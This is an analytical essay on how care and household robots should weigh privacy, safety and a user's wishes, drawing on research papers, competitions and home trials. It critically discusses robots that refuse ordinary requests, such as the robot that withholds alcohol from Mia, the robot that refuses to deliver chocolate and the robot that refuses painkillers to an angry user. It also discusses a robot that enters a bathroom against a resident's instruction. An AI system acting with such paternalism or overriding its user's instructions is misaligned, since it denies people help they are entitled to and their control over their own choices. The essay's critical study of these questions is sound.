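Ramanayake and Nallur (2023), in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, start from the observation that people sometimes deliberately break a rule to benefit someone else. They simulated a robot that follows an older woman living alone and records her daily activities. She goes into the bathroom, tells the robot not to follow, and hasn't come out after an unusually long time. The robot can stay outside, go in, or drive to its charging station.

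The robot's basic software proposes possible actions, and an ethical layer then assesses them in three ways:

- A rule checker marks each action as allowed or forbidden. One rule forbids the robot to enter a room after the resident has told it to stay out.
- A calculator scores each action for the resident's autonomy, her wellbeing and the robot's availability, which depends on its battery. The wellbeing score falls the longer the robot can't see her, and the rate depends on her health and on past emergencies.
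- An evaluator looks up the three most similar cases in a store of expert opinions, which an experienced elder-care practitioner checked. It also consults the robot's "character", a set of priorities from 1 to 10. In the experiment, wellbeing had 9 and the other two had 3 each.

The robot strongly favours breaking a rule only when the expert opinions and its character both support doing so. Ramanayake and Nallur compared it with a robot that always obeyed the rules and a utilitarian one that added up the scores. Bathroom visits in the simulation lasted ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes.

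| Simulated case | Rule-following robot | Utilitarian robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ten-minute visit | Stays outside | Stays outside | Stays outside |
| Resident never comes out | Never checks | Checks after a long wait | Checks after about 15 minutes |
| Resident comes out after 20 minutes | Respects her privacy | Respects her privacy | Intrudes for nothing |
| Robot's battery is very low | Doesn't check | Leaves as soon as it needs charging | Stays as long as it can, charges, then checks |
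| Resident has been injured there before | Not described in detail | Checks sooner, but still late | Checks earlier to suit the risk |

The rule-bending robot did best when something was wrong, but the experiment favoured it. Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately gave the rule-following robot incomplete rules, reasoning that real rules are incomplete too. A designer who noticed the gap could write a better rule, such as "stay out, but check after 15 minutes". The robots also couldn't knock, speak or phone. A robot that could ask "are you all right?" through the door would seldom need to choose between respecting the resident's privacy and protecting her life.

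Needless intrusions could also be frequent. If the lengths of her bathroom visits follow a bell curve, about one in six lasts more than 15 minutes. At six visits a day, the robot would come in on her about once a day, after she had told it not to. She would probably start locking the door, which would make a real emergency more dangerous.

This robot bends a rule that protects the resident's privacy in order to protect her health. The experiment does not involve collisions with people, so it is compatible with Poulsen's order of priorities and does not support letting a robot override its own protective stop.

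There is a good reason not to let a robot override its safety layer, which exists partly for when the rest of the software is wrong. If a camera mistakes a person for a heap of washing, the program that decides whether to make an exception will rely on the same mistake. An engineer can instead write the exception in advance, so that it can be tested like any other safety function. For example, the exception could let the robot reverse slowly along the path it has just travelled, provided its rear sensors show that the path is clear.

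### Whose values fill the remaining room?

Within the safety limits, somebody still has to decide how long the robot waits before it calls and how much it may intrude. Susan and Michael Anderson based their medicine reminder on the judgements of ethics experts. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2019) objects that it's unclear who counts as an expert in ethics and that reasonable people weigh the same values differently, so she would ask the people who need care instead.

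In her plan, researchers would first interview older people to find out which values matter to them in care. They would then write scenarios in which those values conflict, and programmers would translate the scenarios into a form the robot can process. Each new user would choose what the robot should do in each scenario, and the robot would use the answers to build a profile of how that user ranks the values. The list of values would stay fixed, but the robot would keep adjusting their weights as the user commented on its decisions.

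One of Misselhorn's scenarios, which is close to the hallway case, concerns how often and how obtrusively the robot should intervene if its user isn't moving. A user who fears lying helpless may want it to check on her often and to phone if she doesn't answer, while one who hates fuss may prefer it to check rarely and quietly. Both preferences are reasonable, and a manufacturer that chose one setting for everybody would overrule some of its customers.

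But people's priorities may change in an emergency. A woman who has never fallen may rank privacy first, then regret it when she is lying on the floor with a broken hip. The robot could reduce this problem by asking her again after any fall or illness, and by always letting a direct request for help override her profile.

Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, develops the design into a "moral avatar", a robot that represents or extends its user's moral character. The user trains it through explicit scenarios and can override any of its decisions. This training is cumbersome, but a robot that inferred the user's values by watching her might violate her privacy. Misselhorn argues that the avatar doesn't take moral decisions away from the user, because it decides only when the user can't. She considers remote control by the user insufficient because it couldn't provide services such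 as medicine reminders. However, an ordinary timer can give reminders, so that example doesn't show that the robot needs moral judgement.

She limits the avatar to people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired. That excludes Brian Marquis, who has a robot largely because of his dementia. It also doesn't resolve the case of the woman whose infection makes her confused for a week. Her profile was accurate when she made it, but her override may now work against her.

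The avatar also monitors itself and turns itself off if it detects a safety problem. That's sensible when a robot is fetching a newspaper, but if the fault appears while its user is lying on the floor, the robot should at least send a message before it shuts down.

In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, Millar (2016) discusses moral decisions that designers make without recognising them as such. In a hypothetical example, Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic who has broken her pelvis and an arm, goes home early from hospital with a care robot. She keeps asking it for alcohol, and one afternoon it calculates that she has exceeded its programmed safety profile and refuses to bring more. The manufacturer may have added the limit to avoid liability, but Mia would have fetched the drink herself if she could walk. Millar considers the refusal a form of paternalism that doctors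 have rightly given up.

The case exposes a weakness in any safety layer that always takes priority, because a designer can put almost anything into it by calling it safety. Alongside a limit on wheel speed, which protects everyone from injury by the robot, a designer could add a limit on drinks, which protects Mia from her own choice. If nobody can override either limit, her values have little influence on what the robot does. Poulsen's order works better if the layer covers only harms that the robot itself would inflict by moving, falling or gripping, and the wine, the cigarettes and the refused tablets are settled with the user.

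Millar's remedy is a worksheet in 12 sections, which he fills in for Mia as an example. He sets five requirements for any such tool:

- It should demand more scrutiny where the possible harm is greater.
- It should start from the user's experience.
- It should accept that people treat robots as social partners.
- It should help designers follow a proposed code of ethics for human-robot interaction.
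- It should help them separate acceptable features from unacceptable ones.

The worksheet requires designers to list several options that support the user's autonomy to different degrees, and to give reasons for those they accept. Van Wynsberghe and a co-author had argued that only trained ethicists could do this kind of evaluation, and that they should join the design team. Millar replies that ethicists are scarce, and that engineers can learn to handle common cases and refer the hard ones. A worksheet can't guarantee a good answer, but designers would at least have to write down why the hallway robot waits ten minutes and not two.

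Alan Winfield, in Poulsen and colleagues, would want a public consultation before anyone used robots that reason explicitly about ethics, if they ever became practical. Once they were in use, he would want them regulated more strictly than other robots.

### Rules from two competitions

The organisers of two competitions asked researchers to write such rules for particular settings. *Roboethics as a Design Challenge* (2022) describes the first, held at the RO-MAN conference in 2021, where teams programmed a simulated mobile robot that delivers items in a home. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes the household: a single mother who is a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The house also contains alcohol, confidential work documents and a handgun. Seven teams tried the task, but only one made a full submission.

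That team treated the robot as an extension of the mother, so it would do only what she would accept doing herself. Only an item's owner can have it delivered to anyone in the house. The robot refuses deliveries that would create a hazard, brings no alcohol while the mother is out, and hands things only to people who know how to use them. It also refuses if someone who shouldn't have the item is near the person asking. When the daughter asks it to take chocolate to the baby, it refuses because the dog is in the room and chocolate could harm the dog.

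To follow that last rule, the robot has to tell a dog from a baby, so even a short list of rules can depend on recognition. Refusing is also a crude fallback, because the robot could instead ask the daughter to put the dog in another room, or wait for the dog to leave. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* describes the reaction of the judges, and of 172 people in an online poll, as positive but critical.

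Making the robot an extension of one person is a simple answer to whose values count. It works for a woman who lives alone and bought the robot herself. If her daughter bought it, the same principle could make the robot an extension of the daughter, who may care more about safety than her mother does.

Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) based the robot in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* on guide dogs, which learn to disobey commands that would lead their handlers into danger. The robot starts with standing objectives, such as the resident's health. It then finds out what the resident currently wants, infers how he plans to get it, checks whether that plan conflicts with the standing objectives, and tries to resolve any conflict. In their example, Mohammed, a resident with breathing problems and depression, asks the robot to help him relax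 by bringing his bag from another room. It offers him chewing gum, but he insists on the bag. The robot concludes that he wants the cigarettes that may be inside, explains that it can't bring them, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

Mohammed's insistence on having his own bag is weak evidence that he wants to smoke. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might contain a phone he wants to use, and that he might prefer smoking to good health if the choice were his. They also acknowledge that their proposed framework doesn't specify which ethical considerations should count, or what to do when several users disagree. They had not yet tested it. Asking Mohammed what he wanted from the bag would have been simpler than guessing, and would have let him have his phone if that was what he wanted.

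### When the safety layer causes the harm

If the safety layer always has priority, it can halt the robot however good the robot's judgement is. Halting then causes the same harms as before, including late doses of medication and long waits on the floor after a fall.

This objection is weaker in the hallway case because the robot can speak and phone without moving its wheels. The designer has to make sure that a protective stop cuts power to the motors but leaves the microphone, loudspeaker and phone connection working. She also has to list a fall among the situations in which the robot may act, because Poulsen allows ethical decisions only in predetermined situations. A robot whose designers thought only about deliveries would not be allowed to respond to anything else.

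The objection is more serious when helping requires movement. Suppose the robot has no signal in the hallway and needs to go back to the kitchen to make the call. If its restart interlock requires somebody to press a button, the robot will stay where it is. A rule that allows it to reverse would solve this case, but not every case.

Poulsen's wheelchair shows a problem that fixed safety limits leave unsolved. Its user is trying to leave a kitchen that is filling with smoke, but a fallen stool blocks the door. He could push it aside at walking pace with little risk to himself, but the chair detects an obstacle and locks the controls. The designer could let him override the lock, but then the safety layer would no longer always take priority, and he could run over a child he hadn't seen in the smoke. The designer could instead train the chair to tell stools from children, but then the safety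 layer would depend on recognition, which would have to be as reliable as the brakes.

Another option is to let the chair touch things, within strict limits on speed and force. The safety layer would still always override other commands, but it would prevent injury rather than contact. That might work if the obstacle were a stool or a healthy adult, but not if it were a woman on the floor with a broken hip. A robot in her hallway could therefore use this option only after establishing that she wasn't the obstacle.

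## What it costs when a care robot stops

A robot that stops more readily is less likely to hurt anyone by moving, but it more often leaves someone waiting for a delivery that doesn't come. This trade-off is easy to accept if the wait does no harm, or if any harm it does isn't counted against the robot.

### No worse off than without the robot

*Good Things Come in Trees* (Tuttösí, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best short defence of that view. It describes rules for a household robot that fetches objects, under which the robot declines a request when in doubt. The average user can then fetch the object herself, which is a nuisance but leaves her no worse off than "if the robot were not present".

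The argument was meant for refused requests, but it also applies to a robot stuck in a hallway. The woman can walk to the robot and take her tablets off its tray, much as she used to walk to the kitchen. If she can't walk that far, a defender of the argument can say that she couldn't have reached the kitchen either, so the robot has left her no worse off.

The phrase "if the robot were not present" has two meanings. It could mean the same evening with the robot removed, or the life she would have had if nobody had bought the robot. In the second case, a carer might still come every evening with the tablets. If the family or the care service cancelled those visits because of the robot, she is worse off when it stops than if nobody had bought it.

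One reason for building such robots is to save on staff. Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues (2023), in *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare*, reviewed 20 research projects from 2008 to 2021, and they list "support or even replacement of trained personnel" as a way for robots to cut costs. This is a hope and doesn't show that any care service has cut its visits. But they expect Europe to have only about two people of working age for each person aged 65 or over by 2050, so the temptation to save on staff will grow.

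How much harm a robot's failures do depends on what the robot is compared with, as an invented example shows. Suppose a carer used to bring the woman's tablets and missed one evening in 100, or about four a year. The robot that replaces him fails on one evening in 20, or about 18 a year. On each of those 18 evenings, the manufacturer can truthfully say that she would have had no tablets if the robot had vanished that afternoon, but she still misses about 14 more doses a year than she did with the carer. If instead nobody used to visit and she forgot her tablets one evening in five, the same robot prevents about 55 missed doses a year.

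So the "no worse off" argument can be right for one household and wrong for another with an identical robot. It is also stronger for medication than for falls. A woman who gets more of her doses than she did before she had the robot may still lie on the floor all night after a fall, because the carer who would have found her no longer comes.

Where the medicine is kept is another weak point in the argument. If the robot now carries tablets that used to be beside her chair, a halt keeps her from medicine she could once reach. The rules that Tuttösí and colleagues propose could also keep her from it. They classify medicines with overdose potential as "mind-altering" objects. A request for one starts a four-hour period of extra checks, and a refusal restarts it. The robot also estimates the user's emotions and in most cases refuses such objects to someone who seems extremely angry.

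Tuttösí and colleagues intend these precautions to reduce the risk of suicide and other harm. But a woman whose painkiller is late may well be angry. If the robot refuses her and restarts the waiting period, she is worse off than when she kept a packet of painkillers in her bedside drawer.

### Which late doses do harm

Someone who takes a cholesterol tablet at breakfast instead of bedtime will not notice any difference, but a late dose can matter a great deal for conditions such as Parkinson's disease and diabetes.

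Levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, acts for only a few hours. In the later stages of the disease, a dose can wear off before the next is due, and the person may then become stiff and slow, or unable to walk or swallow safely. Quality standards in England ask hospitals and care homes to give levodopa within 30 minutes of each patient's prescribed time. A robot can wait ten minutes for a cat and stay within that limit, but a three-hour wait far exceeds it.

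The "no worse off" argument relies on the user being able to fetch the medicine herself. This is also a particular problem with levodopa, because a missed dose can take away that ability. She may be able to walk down the hallway to the robot at six o'clock, but by eight, without her tablet, she may be unable to get out of her chair, or she may try and fall.

When a robot stops while helping someone with insulin, the harm depends on the type of diabetes and the type of insulin. A person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, and going without any can cause a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, sometimes in less than a day. Many people with type 2 diabetes have more leeway. People take rapid-acting insulin with meals, so a robot can also do harm by stopping halfway through a task. If it brings the injection but gets stuck before delivering dinner, the person's blood sugar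 may fall dangerously low.

A late delivery can be worse than none, because taking two doses of some medicines close together is more dangerous than skipping one. Suppose a sleeping cat blocks the hallway for three hours, and the robot restarts by itself when the cat moves. It then brings the evening tablets shortly before the night-time ones are due. The restart rule should therefore depend on the time as well as on whether the path is clear. For each medicine, a doctor or pharmacist could set the hour after which the robot should ask someone before delivering it.

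None of this shows how often a halted robot would make somebody ill, which depends on how many users take such medicines, how often the robot halts, and how long the halts last.

### How often robots got stuck in people's homes

*User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that placed a wheeled robot, Giraff-X, in the homes of older people in Milan and in Badajoz, Spain. It reports results for ten people aged 65 to 84, all living alone and without cognitive impairment. Each had the robot for at least ten weeks, for a total of 132 weeks.

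The jobs were easier than a tablet round because the robot didn't have to carry anything. It left its charging station, searched for the person, drove up to her, and gave a reminder, asked a question or asked her to step on the scales. The system requested 1,539 jobs. The robots completed 1,130, failed at 177 and did not perform the other 232.

Luperto and colleagues report a success rate of 86%, which excludes the jobs the robots did not perform. They regard those as a good outcome because the system recognised that the circumstances were wrong and postponed the job to another day. That is reasonable for a weighing, but postponing a dose due this evening amounts to failing. If postponed jobs count as failures, the robots missed 27% of the jobs. The robots were not responsible for all of these, since the person was out for about 5% of the requests and a human carer would have found nobody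 at home either.

The robot completed 89% of the requested jobs in the best home and 47% in the worst. In the worst home, it failed outright only once but did not perform 61 of its 117 jobs.

The same robots drove for 488 hours without colliding with a user or damaging furniture, although they lost track of their position 455 times in almost 14 kilometres, or about once every 30 metres. By the standard of the protective stop, the trial was a success, but the robots still missed a quarter of their appointments.

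Several people complained that the robot stood motionless for minutes after talking to them, because they were blocking its way back to the charging station. One man had stood in its path to keep an eye on it, and he told the technicians that he no longer felt confident or safe. Once the technicians explained the problem, people learned to step aside. This solved the problem easily and completely, but only for users who could stand up and reach a technician by phone.

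The same man had had a worse night a few days earlier. At midnight, a microphone wrongly detected a call for help, and the robot went looking for him. It searched for about half an hour but couldn't reach him because his bedroom door was closed. On its way back, it got stuck at a half-closed door and asked aloud for help, which woke him. He cancelled the job and went back to bed. Two hours later, with its battery nearly empty, the robot woke him again, and he took it back to the charging station.

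Another user came home after a few days away and found her robot switched off in the middle of a room. It had lost contact with its charging station, tried to dock again but couldn't in the dark, and shut itself down.

The shutdown was part of the design. After three failed attempts to dock, the robot asked the user to clear the way, push it home or contact a technician. If she didn't answer, it kept trying until its battery fell below 10%, then switched itself off without phoning anyone. The homes had microphones that listened for calls for help, so a woman who had fallen might have been heard if she could still shout. Otherwise, she would have depended on a technician noticing something odd on the monitoring system.

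The trial probably makes robots look more reliable than they would be in an ordinary home. Luperto and colleagues accepted only apartments without pets, rugs or stairs. The system scheduled its jobs between nine in the morning and seven in the evening, which would rule out a late medication round. The researchers also left out four of the 14 people they had recruited, including one whose internet connection was so poor that the robot hardly moved. Leaving that person out makes sense for judging the robot itself, but a family that depends on the robot still loses its help when the connection fails.

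The researchers had seen little sign of these problems in the laboratory, where navigation, docking and speech recognition each succeeded in well over 90% of trials. When they then tried the robot for nine days in a cluttered Milan apartment, it completed 113 of 116 jobs but failed to dock 22 times. Gaps narrower than 70 centimetres also slowed it much more often than they had expected.

An earlier European trial is less informative about halts. Hobbit robots, designed to help older people feel safe at home, spent three weeks in each of 18 households in Austria, Sweden and Greece. Bajones, Weiss and Vincze analysed the robots' logs in *Log Data Analysis of Long-Term Household Trials*. Users most often asked the robot to come to them, and the tables show 2,458 such calls. The software logged 1,261 of them (51%) as cancelled.

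That doesn't mean Hobbit got stuck half the time, because the software also recorded a cancellation whenever a user gave a new command before the robot had finished the old one. The robot caused some cancellations itself, for example by driving off to recharge while somebody was playing a game on it. A bug also stopped the logging on 119 of the 371 days, and the researchers could recover data for only 36 of those. Bajones and colleagues conclude that logs are useful only alongside the users' own accounts. The same caution applies to measuring how often a robot halts, since a log may show when the robot stopped moving but not that the user went to bed without the tablets it was bringing.

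### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also stand still when nothing is inside its protective field. This can happen when its planning software classifies every path as unsafe. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

The robot stops because its planner predicts where each person nearby could be over the next few seconds and avoids all those places. Those areas grow as it predicts further ahead. A person who may set off in any direction at 1.6 metres per second could be anywhere within 1.6 metres after one second and within 3.2 metres after two. In a hallway 90 centimetres wide, the predicted area soon reaches from wall to wall. If the robot must stay out of that area, it will not move, even if the woman is standing against the wall and waiting for it to pass.

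One remedy is to let the robot pass closer to people. *EvoPlan* (2026) shows that this can lead to collisions. In a computer simulation of a factory, a robot carried out five tasks among as many as 50 pedestrians. With ten pedestrians, it stayed about a metre from everyone and hit no one. As the floor became more crowded, no route stayed 1.2 metres from everyone, so the planner allowed smaller gaps to keep the robot moving. With 50 pedestrians, the robot averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

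At 50 pedestrians, each person had about 24 square metres of floor, roughly the size of a living room. The comparison with a home is loose, though, because the simulated pedestrians kept walking, whereas a woman at home spends much of the evening in a chair. The simulation shows that a planner can keep a robot moving by allowing contact with people. It doesn't show that this contact was necessary, since a robot that halted in the thickest part of the crowd might have collided less.

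A better remedy is to predict people's movements more accurately and move with them. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes a robot that follows the flow of the crowd. The robot crossed part of a busy science museum 20 times during a holiday, often past about ten people, without freezing or colliding. But a human supervisor walked with it, and it moved by itself only while the supervisor held its handle. Visitors may have made way for the supervisor. Twenty crossings are also too few to rule out a fairly common fault. If the robot froze on one crossing in ten, it would still have about a 12% chance of completing 20 without freezing.

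*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report the simulated crowd's density or test the robot in denser crowds than those it was developed for. This makes it hard to tell whether the robots would succeed elsewhere.

Homes are seldom crowded, but one person is enough to keep a robot from moving, as happened when a man stood watching his Giraff-X. A home robot has an advantage over the museum robot because it can ask the only person in the room to step aside, but this helps only if that person can hear the request and move.

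### Stopping suddenly and starting again

Halting can also injure people directly. In an example that Scheutz calls hypothetical but not unlikely, a worker is injured by running into a robot that has suddenly stopped. The physics of such a collision is simple enough to check for a home.

Suppose the woman is walking with a frame half a metre behind her robot, both moving at 0.6 metres per second. If the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it travels another 0.18 metres before stopping. If she takes one second to react, she covers 0.6 metres before she starts to slow down, and the gap shrinks to 0.08 metres. If the robot brakes three times as hard, it travels only 0.06 metres, and she walks into it. Braking harder therefore makes the robot less likely to hit someone in front of it but more likely to be hit by someone behind. Designers could reduce this risk by making the robot drive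 more slowly whenever its rear sensors detect somebody close behind.

In Scheutz's other household example, the restart causes the harm. A cat jumps onto a stopped robot vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner then starts moving quickly, and the frightened cat jumps off and sprains its leg. A short warning sound and a slow start would probably have prevented the injury, even if the robot had not detected the cat.

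People can also trip over a stopped robot. The danger is greatest at night, when someone walking to the bathroom may not see a robot that has shut down in the hallway. A small light would help, but users in the Hobbit trials wanted their robot dark and silent at night. A light that comes on only when the robot is away from its charging station might meet both needs, provided the robot keeps enough battery power for it.

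Somebody also has to be able to move a stopped robot. In a hospital corridor, a porter can push a stalled delivery robot out of the way of a bed. Giraff-X had a button that disconnected its motors so that its user could push it by hand. This is useful, but a woman who needs a robot to carry her tablets may not be strong enough to push it.

### How people judge a robot that does nothing

Experiments by Bertram Malle and his colleagues suggest that people judge a machine more harshly than a person for failing to act. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes two online studies, with 316 participants, about a runaway vehicle that would kill four people unless somebody diverted it, which would kill one other person. Participants expected a robot to divert the vehicle, and they judged it more severely than a human if it did not.

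Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found the same asymmetry in three further studies. Faced with the same dilemma, participants blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, but did the opposite with humans. Komatsu and colleagues later reported a similar result in Japan, where participants rated a robot more negatively than a human for not acting. In another experiment, however, people blamed a robot equally whichever choice it made.

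*Why people judge humans differently from machines* also describes a set of more than 80 experiments that may explain this. They suggest that people judge machines mainly by the outcome and humans more by their intentions. If so, explaining that the robot in the hallway was following a sensible rule will not help a manufacturer much, because people will judge the robot mainly by what happened to the woman on the floor.

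*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants in which the decision-maker had to choose whom to rescue after an accident and could not choose to do nothing. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident, so people don't simply want robots to save as many lives as possible. The preference for saving the greater number appears when the alternative is to do nothing, which suggests that it may partly be a dislike of robots that stand by.

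These results apply only loosely to the hallway case. The participants judged imaginary emergencies in which acting meant killing somebody, but a care robot can phone for help without killing anyone. People would probably be even less forgiving of a robot that failed to make a call, though the experiments did not test that. Blame is also poor evidence of wrongdoing, because people can blame a machine unfairly. The experiments are better evidence that the public may not accept "it only stopped" as an excuse.

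### When would driving on be better?

A simple calculation can compare the harm of halting with the harm of moving. Suppose something blocks the hallway, and the robot could squeeze past it or push it gently aside. Let p be the chance that doing so injures somebody, and H the harm of that injury. Let M be the harm of missing the dose, and q the chance that a person will bring the dose anyway if the robot stops.

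Driving on has an expected cost of p × H. Staying put has an expected cost of (1 − q) × M, because the woman misses her dose only if nobody else brings it. Driving on is therefore better only if

p × H < (1 − q) × M

If H = 50 and M = 1, an injury is 50 times as bad as a missed dose. These numbers are invented, like all the others in this example. If somebody will almost certainly bring the dose (q = 0.9), p must be below 0.002, or one in 500. If nobody will (q = 0), p must be below 0.02, or one in 50. The table shows the highest acceptable value of p for other cases with H = 50.

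| Harm of missing the dose (M) | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, such as a vitamin tablet | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10, such as a time-critical medicine | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Cancelling the carer's visits moves the household from the left of the table towards the right. The robot is then allowed to take ten times as much risk, although it is no better at avoiding people than before. This uncomfortable result is a reason to keep some human backup for the most important medicines.

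The thresholds also look less cautious when the robot makes the same choice repeatedly. If something blocks the hallway once a week and the robot drives on each time at a 0.02 risk of injuring somebody, it has about a 65% chance of causing an injury within a year. At 0.002, the chance is about 10%. Under the formula, this is acceptable because 50 doses saved are worth one injury. A designer who finds a 65% chance intolerable must therefore think an injury is more than 50 times as bad as a missed dose.

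The bottom right corner of the table is even harder to accept, because it would let the robot drive on at a one-in-five risk of injury. Many people would reject that risk because they think doing harm is worse than allowing it. If they counted an injury the robot inflicts as, say, ten times worse than its physical severity, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. The formula also assumes driving on always delivers the dose. If it does so only four times in five, every threshold falls by a fifth.

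The calculation so far leaves out the fallbacks, which often lead to less expected harm than either option. Suppose M = 1, nobody is due to visit, and driving on carries a risk of 0.01. The expected harm is 1 if the robot stops silently and 0.5 if it drives on. If it phones the daughter instead, there is an 80% chance that she or a neighbour will bring the dose in time, so the expected harm falls to 0.2, or 0.25 if the nuisance of the call counts as 0.05. Driving on would then be better than calling only if its risk were below 0.005.

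The result depends on p, which is close to zero for a laundry bag and very high for a woman on the floor. A robot that can't tell them apart has to use an average. If one blockage in 100 is a person, and pushing on would injure her half the time, the average risk is 0.005. With q = 0 and M = 1, that is well below the threshold of 0.02. If its only options were to push on or stay put, a robot following the formula would push on every time, even when the obstacle was the woman.

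## Telling people, pets and objects apart

A designer can keep a robot from pushing past the fallen woman by making it halt for everything or by making it identify what is in front of it before it moves. Halting for everything is enough only if the same response is right for a bag, a cat and a person.

A single response to people, pets and objects is enough for the first second. After that, it can still work if the robot asks a question and phones somebody when no answer comes. The fallen woman would get help even if the robot's camera didn't recognise her, because the robot would act on her answer or her silence.

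Once the robot is allowed to act less carefully, it can no longer respond to every obstacle in the same way. Pushing an obstacle aside, driving round it, or treating its silence as no cause for concern is safe only if the obstacle isn't a person. Recognition is therefore mainly useful for determining when the robot can take less care.

### Detecting, recognising and ranking

Telling people, pets and objects apart requires a robot to detect that something is there, recognise what it is, and act on some ranking of how much it matters compared with, for example, delivering medication on time.

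Ranking a cat's safety above delivering a vitamin pill on time is a moral judgement that sensor data cannot settle. Recognizing a cat is a factual matter, but a designer who trains the software on only two categories, "person" and "object", has already decided that the robot will treat a cat as an object. She also decides which mistakes she would rather the robot made.

Even detection involves a choice of this kind, because whoever selects and mounts the sensors decides how small or low to the ground something can be before the robot may miss it.

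The robot must detect and recognise people, pets and objects itself, because the designer isn't there when it encounters them. But the designer can rank them in advance, so the robot can act on a moral ranking without making one.

### A table of rules for the hallway

Alejandro Rosas thinks this is all today's care robots need. In his contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, he argues that a patient's needs are just facts. Some, such as a medical condition, are lasting, and the robot picks up others as they arise, for instance when the patient asks for something. Once the robot has the facts, it follows rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". The rules follow from ethical principles, but "the robot does not use such principles, only the programmers do."

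He makes this claim only for robots that work in a limited domain of facts, where few moral rules apply. He would handle most dilemmas the same way, by having programmers build in what the law requires. If a robot does wrong because it got the facts wrong, he holds the designer responsible.

A designer could write the following table for a hallway robot that is able to push things.

| What the robot recognises | What it does | The designer's reason |
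|---|---|---|
| A person lying down | Keeps its distance, asks if she needs help, and phones if she gives no clear answer within a minute | Her life matters more than her privacy |
| A person standing or sitting | Asks to pass, and waits | It is her hallway |
| An animal | Waits, and tells the woman after 20 minutes | Hurting an animal is usually worse than a late tablet |
| An object | Asks the woman to move it, and nudges it aside if she doesn't answer | Nobody can hurt a laundry bag |
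| Something it can't identify | Acts as if a person were lying there | This mistake does the least harm |

The program needs only the first two columns. The third can stay in the designer's head.

The table would work on most evenings, but it could fail if, for example, the woman has fallen and her cat has settled on her chest. If the software reports only the most prominent thing in the picture, it may report the cat, and the robot would then wait 20 minutes and tell the woman that her cat is in the way. The designer can prevent this by making the software label everything it finds and give people priority over animals. *Omobot* (Ahamad, Ataei and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar precaution in a small robot that searches a home for people who have fallen. Earlier fall-detecting robots classified each whole picture as "fall" or "no fall". This one classifies each person in the picture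 separately, so a husband standing in the doorway doesn't stop it from detecting that his wife is on the floor.

An urn is harder to deal with. The woman has taken her husband's ashes down to dust the shelf, left the urn on the floor and dozed off in her chair. The robot correctly recognises an object, gets no answer and nudges it over. Better recognition wouldn't reliably help, because many urns look like vases and only somebody who knows the household can say how much this one matters. The designer could let the robot push only things the woman has approved, such as laundry bags and slippers.

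Suppose a visiting friend's assistance dog is lying across the hallway. Under the table's rule, the robot waits, which would be right for a sleeping pet. But trainers teach some dogs to stay beside an owner who has collapsed. If the friend is lying just inside the bathroom, out of the camera's view, the robot would only wait for the dog to move, even though the dog is the best available evidence that somebody needs help.

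The designer can add a row for each of these cases once she has thought of it. Scheutz objects that the world is open, so robots will keep meeting things that nobody anticipated. He also asks what a robot should do when it doesn't know how much harm somebody might suffer, and points out that finding out can itself be risky. In the hallway, the robot might drive closer to an unclear heap for a better view, which it shouldn't do if the heap is a person.

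The table's last row handles much of this well, since the robot asks about anything unfamiliar and then makes a phone call. But that row applies only when the robot fails to identify something. It didn't help with the urn or the dog, because the robot identified both correctly and the table prescribed the wrong response.

Rosas himself expects rules of this kind to become inadequate. Once robots can move around freely and learn and reason about facts in any domain, he thinks they will have to make their own ethical decisions, both to help people and to avoid harming them. That seemed distant in 2019. Multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text, can now name far more than four kinds of obstacle, and such a model might well suggest that the vase on the floor could be an urn. That doesn't guarantee it would judge well what to do about it.

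### LADYBIRD, a vacuum cleaner that spares beetles

The machine ethicist Oliver Bendel has written down a set of rules like this for a real product. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up spiders and beetles along with the crumbs. Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, describes one that would spare ladybirds, which many people like and which help gardeners by eating aphids. It follows a decision tree:

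1. While it is vacuuming, it checks whether anything is in its path.
2. If something is, it checks whether the thing is an animal. If not, the tree moves on to other considerations.
3. If it is an animal, the robot checks its size. A cat is too big for the suction nozzle to harm, but a ladybird is not, so for a ladybird the robot stops at once.

All three checks concern facts. The moral judgement lies in the decision to stop for a small animal at all, and Bendel shows it in numbered comments on the branches. Some give moral reasons, and others concern cost or safe operation. He suggests that the comments could also appear in the user manual. They amount to the column that Rosas would leave unwritten, known only to the programmer. Because Bendel writes it down, a buyer can read it and disagree.

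The tree covers only the danger from suction. In Scheutz's example, a cat sitting on a robot vacuum cleaner sprains its leg leaping off as the robot restarts. A check for things in the robot's path would miss the cat. Scheutz adds that such a robot doesn't detect that it has hurt anyone, so it can't learn from the accident.

To recognise a ladybird, Bendel proposed combining a colour sensor, software that measures the spots on the wings, and image recognition of the whole animal. One method alone isn't enough because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots, and the robot should normally clear that up. His students built a prototype in 2017, but they had little time or experience with such systems and used only the colour sensor, according to *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines for the Protection and Preservation* (Bendel, 2022). Their robot recognised a stylised ladybird,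 stopped in front of it and played a woman's cry, though it would presumably have reacted the same way to a red piece of pizza.

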